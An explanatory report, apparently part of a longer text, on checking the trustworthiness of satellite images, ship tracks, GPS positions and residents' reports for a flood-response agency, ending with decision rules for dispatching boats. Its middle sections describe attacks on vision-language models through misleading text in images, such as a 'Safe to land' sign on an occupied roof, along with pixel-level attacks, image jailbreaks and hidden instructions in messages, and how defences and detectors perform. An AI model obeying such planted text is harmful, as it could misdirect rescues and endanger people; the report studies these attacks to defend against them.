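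Crowding also makes it hard to tell whether two images show the same ship. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes software on a satellite that matches ships over 60 metres long from one image to the next. Precision and recall for matches that were plausible in type, size and location were above 0.80 for all but one pair of images. Scores for finding the same ship were lower, particularly in anchorages full of similar vessels.

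A radar detection with no matching broadcast is even weaker evidence of wrongdoing. Many ships have no duty to broadcast, and Paolo and colleagues found that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) therefore treats such a detection as a reason for review, not as proof.

Checks on movement are faster because they don't have to wait for a satellite. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched reports from more than 367,000 vessels for positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and jumps of more than 5 km from the predicted course. They kept only the areas where many ships showed such faults together. This left 31 hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of GPS spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where five months later a container ship ran aground after a spoofing incident.

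A crew that broadcasts a smooth, believable false track would pass these tests. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, also found that innocent faults, such as data gaps and sudden jumps back to port, could resemble spoofing in busy waters. They concluded that the cause cannot be determined from AIS data alone.

The flood agency can apply the same distinction between one ship and many to its field reports. A sudden shift in the positions of many reports suggests interference, while a single misplaced report suggests a mistake, a faulty phone or a lie.

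### Proof of origin

A *digital signature* lets a recipient check who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The issuer computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A forger who replaces the file can compute a new hash but cannot sign it without the secret key.

The C2PA standard attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a picture, and some cameras and phones already produce such records. For satellite images, Europe's Copernicus programme offers a traceability service for checking Sentinel files, but buyers of commercial images have to ask each provider what checks it offers. The agency could reasonably require verified files for its satellite feed, but not for residents' photographs, because most genuine ones will arrive unsigned or will have lost their record on the way.

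The nearest equivalent for positions is Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), in operation since July 2025. Galileo satellites broadcast a code with their orbit and clock data, and release the key for checking it a little later. The receiver stores the code until the key arrives, then verifies the data. By the time a forger learns the key, receivers no longer accept new codes made with it. The receiver must support OSNMA and have its own roughly correct clock.

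Raymaker and colleagues point out that civilian GPS signals are typically unauthenticated. A phone that combines GPS with Galileo could therefore still accept false GPS signals unless its maker has designed it to prefer authenticated ones. OSNMA authenticates the message but not its arrival time, so someone who records real signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay can shift the calculated position while every code remains valid. Anyone can also edit the geotag after the phone calculates its position.

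Networks that monitor navigation frequencies can warn of interference from outside the receiver. ESA describes stations in Amsterdam and Trondheim that do this continuously, and an Austrian project that uses receivers on phone towers and could map interference across a country. With such a map, the agency would know when to distrust coordinates in general, but it could not identify an individual coordinate that had been edited.

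Signatures mainly protect against people who tamper with files between the camera and the agency, and this protection matters most for the satellite feed. They can't show that a scene is what it seems. A signed photograph can be genuine and still show a sign bearing the wrong village's name, or a screen displaying a generated flood. A satellite operator's signature would be just as valid on an image of decoys on the ground.

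### Signs that help and signs that mislead

Writing in an image is harder to handle because some of it, such as a "Road closed" sign or a painted call for help, deserves attention.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a framework to tell helpful signs from misleading ones. It calls a vision-language model three times. The first call lists any text or symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, and classifies them as helpful or misleading. The third plans the action, following the sign if it is helpful and the user's instruction if the sign is misleading.

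The researchers tested seven models on two main tasks, editing pictures and planning how a robot handles objects. The framework cut the average success rate of misleading text to about 2.5%. In the picture-editing task, with the most effective misleading wording and no defense, GPT-4o's plans followed misleading text 29% of the time and helpful text 53% of the time. A filter that removed every embedded instruction reduced both figures to zero. With the framework, the plans followed misleading text less than 1% of the time and helpful text 86% of the time.

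A model can have a low attack rate because it ignores most signs. Without the framework, GPT-5 never followed misleading text in one comparison, but it also followed helpful text only 3.7% of the time. The framework raised the rate for helpful text to 97%. DeepSeek-VL improved less, still following only 38% of helpful text with the framework.

The evidence on drones is limited. Chang and colleagues recreated the rooftop attack from *CHAI* in a simulated emergency landing, with the words "Safe to land" on a roof where people were standing. Qwen2.5-VL chose that roof when used alone but chose a clear one when used with the framework. They report only this case and give no success rate.

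All three calls use the same image and the same model, so the judge is not an independent check. When the researchers computed pixel changes with full access to Qwen2.5-VL, the misleading instruction still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time with the framework in place, compared with 85% to 94% without it. The design also has the planner set aside the user's instruction once the judge approves a sign. It would be safer for the flood agency to let a sign add a request for help or a warning to the officer's list, but never replace an order.

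### Limits outside the model

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed attacks on multimodal models and tested 15 defences. They concluded that limits on what a system may do protected more consistently than attempts to make the model itself robust. They support this with a formula from radio engineering:

$$C=B\log_2(1+S/N)$$

Here *C* is the harm an attacker can cause, *B* represents the actions open to the system, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the attack relative to the noise. If *S*/*N* is 1,000, the logarithm is about 10. A defence that halves the strength of the attack then lowers *C* by only a tenth, whereas blocking half of the actions halves *C*.

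The conclusion follows from the formula, but nobody has shown that the formula describes harm from an AI system, and Sun and colleagues call it an interpretive abstraction. Their experiments are more persuasive. Against image jailbreaks, cleaning the picture became less effective as the attack grew stronger, while cleaning combined with a filter on the model's output kept the attack's success rate at or below 2.5%. The experiments used general image and text models, not geospatial ones.

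Such safeguards differed widely in how many harmless messages they flagged. Against malicious instructions hidden in text messages, one language-model filter stopped nearly every attack but also flagged 69% of harmless messages. A method that counted the tasks in a message flagged 33%. A specially trained detector, DataSentinel, caught every attack and flagged 1%. At these rates, the three methods would hold back about 690, 330 and 10 of every 1,000 genuine field reports the agency received. The language-model filter had trouble with phrases such as "please call me", which people in a flood are likely to write.

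Sun and colleagues count DataSentinel as a system-level defence even though it is itself a trained model, so their survey doesn't cleanly separate fixed rules from better models. The advantage of a fixed rule is that no input can change its limit. The capped scores in the flood map are one such rule, and denying a summary program permission to change the rescue ranking would be another.

Sun and colleagues recommend dividing a system into compartments that each have few permissions, and shutting the system down if the share of harmful outputs among recent high-risk requests passes a threshold. An attacker could trigger this shutdown on purpose, so the agency needs a way to rank villages by hand and has to practise using it.

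### Rules for the flood-response system

Waiting for another satellite is seldom an option. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Europe's rapid mapping service takes a few hours to produce a damage map, mostly through experts' visual interpretation, and that nobody can guarantee which sensor will deliver first after a disaster. The second source will therefore usually be a phone call, a river gauge, a crew or a drone.

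The agency should decide in advance which sources count as separate. A radar image and a call from a resident count as separate, but an optical image and its caption don't. Neither do two photographs from one phone, or a field report and a summary that repeats it.

Under the rules below, one source is enough to put a village on the list, but removing it takes two, because a wasted trip usually does less harm than leaving a village without help. The times are assumptions for the invented agency, which should replace them with figures from its own drills.

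| Situation | Action | Who decides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report of people in danger, boats to spare | Send a boat and call the sender while it travels | Duty officer | No delay; 40 minutes of one boat's time if the report is false |
| The same report, one boat left | Look for a second source for up to 10 minutes, then send the boat unless something contradicts the report | Duty officer | Up to 10 minutes |
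| Optical and radar images disagree about a village | Keep it marked as flooded and ask for a gauge reading or a crew's view | Automatic at first; duty officer after 15 minutes | No delay for that village, but a boat may stand by needlessly |
| New data would drop a village below the point where boats run out | Require two independent sources showing that it is safe | Duty officer | About 20 minutes before the boat is free for others |
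| A report's coordinates conflict with its photograph or place name | Call the sender; if nobody answers, check both places | Call-taker | 5 minutes, or a second trip |
| Many positions shift together | Stop ranking by coordinates and use place names and landmarks | Duty officer | About 2 minutes per report |
| False outputs pass the shutdown threshold | Disconnect the models and rank by hand | Shift supervisor | About 30 minutes to change over |

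The first two rows differ because a wasted trip does more harm when boats are scarce. Suppose 70% of single reports are genuine and each false one wastes 40 minutes of boat time. Sending a boat at once then wastes an average of 12 minutes per report, while waiting ten minutes to check delays genuine rescues by an average of 7 minutes per report. While boats are idle, the wasted time harms nobody, so the officer should send one immediately. When only one boat is left, the wasted time delays somebody else's rescue, so a short check is worth the wait.

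An attacker who learned these rules would report floods that aren't happening, since that takes only one source. The agency can limit the damage by counting all reports from the same phone or web address as one, and by sending no more than a third of its boats to unconfirmed requests. The limit on boats could hold back help from a village whose only report came from its only working phone, so the officer must be able to lift it.

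Officers' time is limited too. If the images conflict for 12 of 60 villages and each case takes 15 minutes to review, one officer needs three hours. Most of those cases won't affect where the boats go, so the officer should start with the villages near the cut-off. The screen should show the original images and reports side by side, with the time and source of each. If it shows only the model's summary, the officer will be checking the false input against a description based on that same input.
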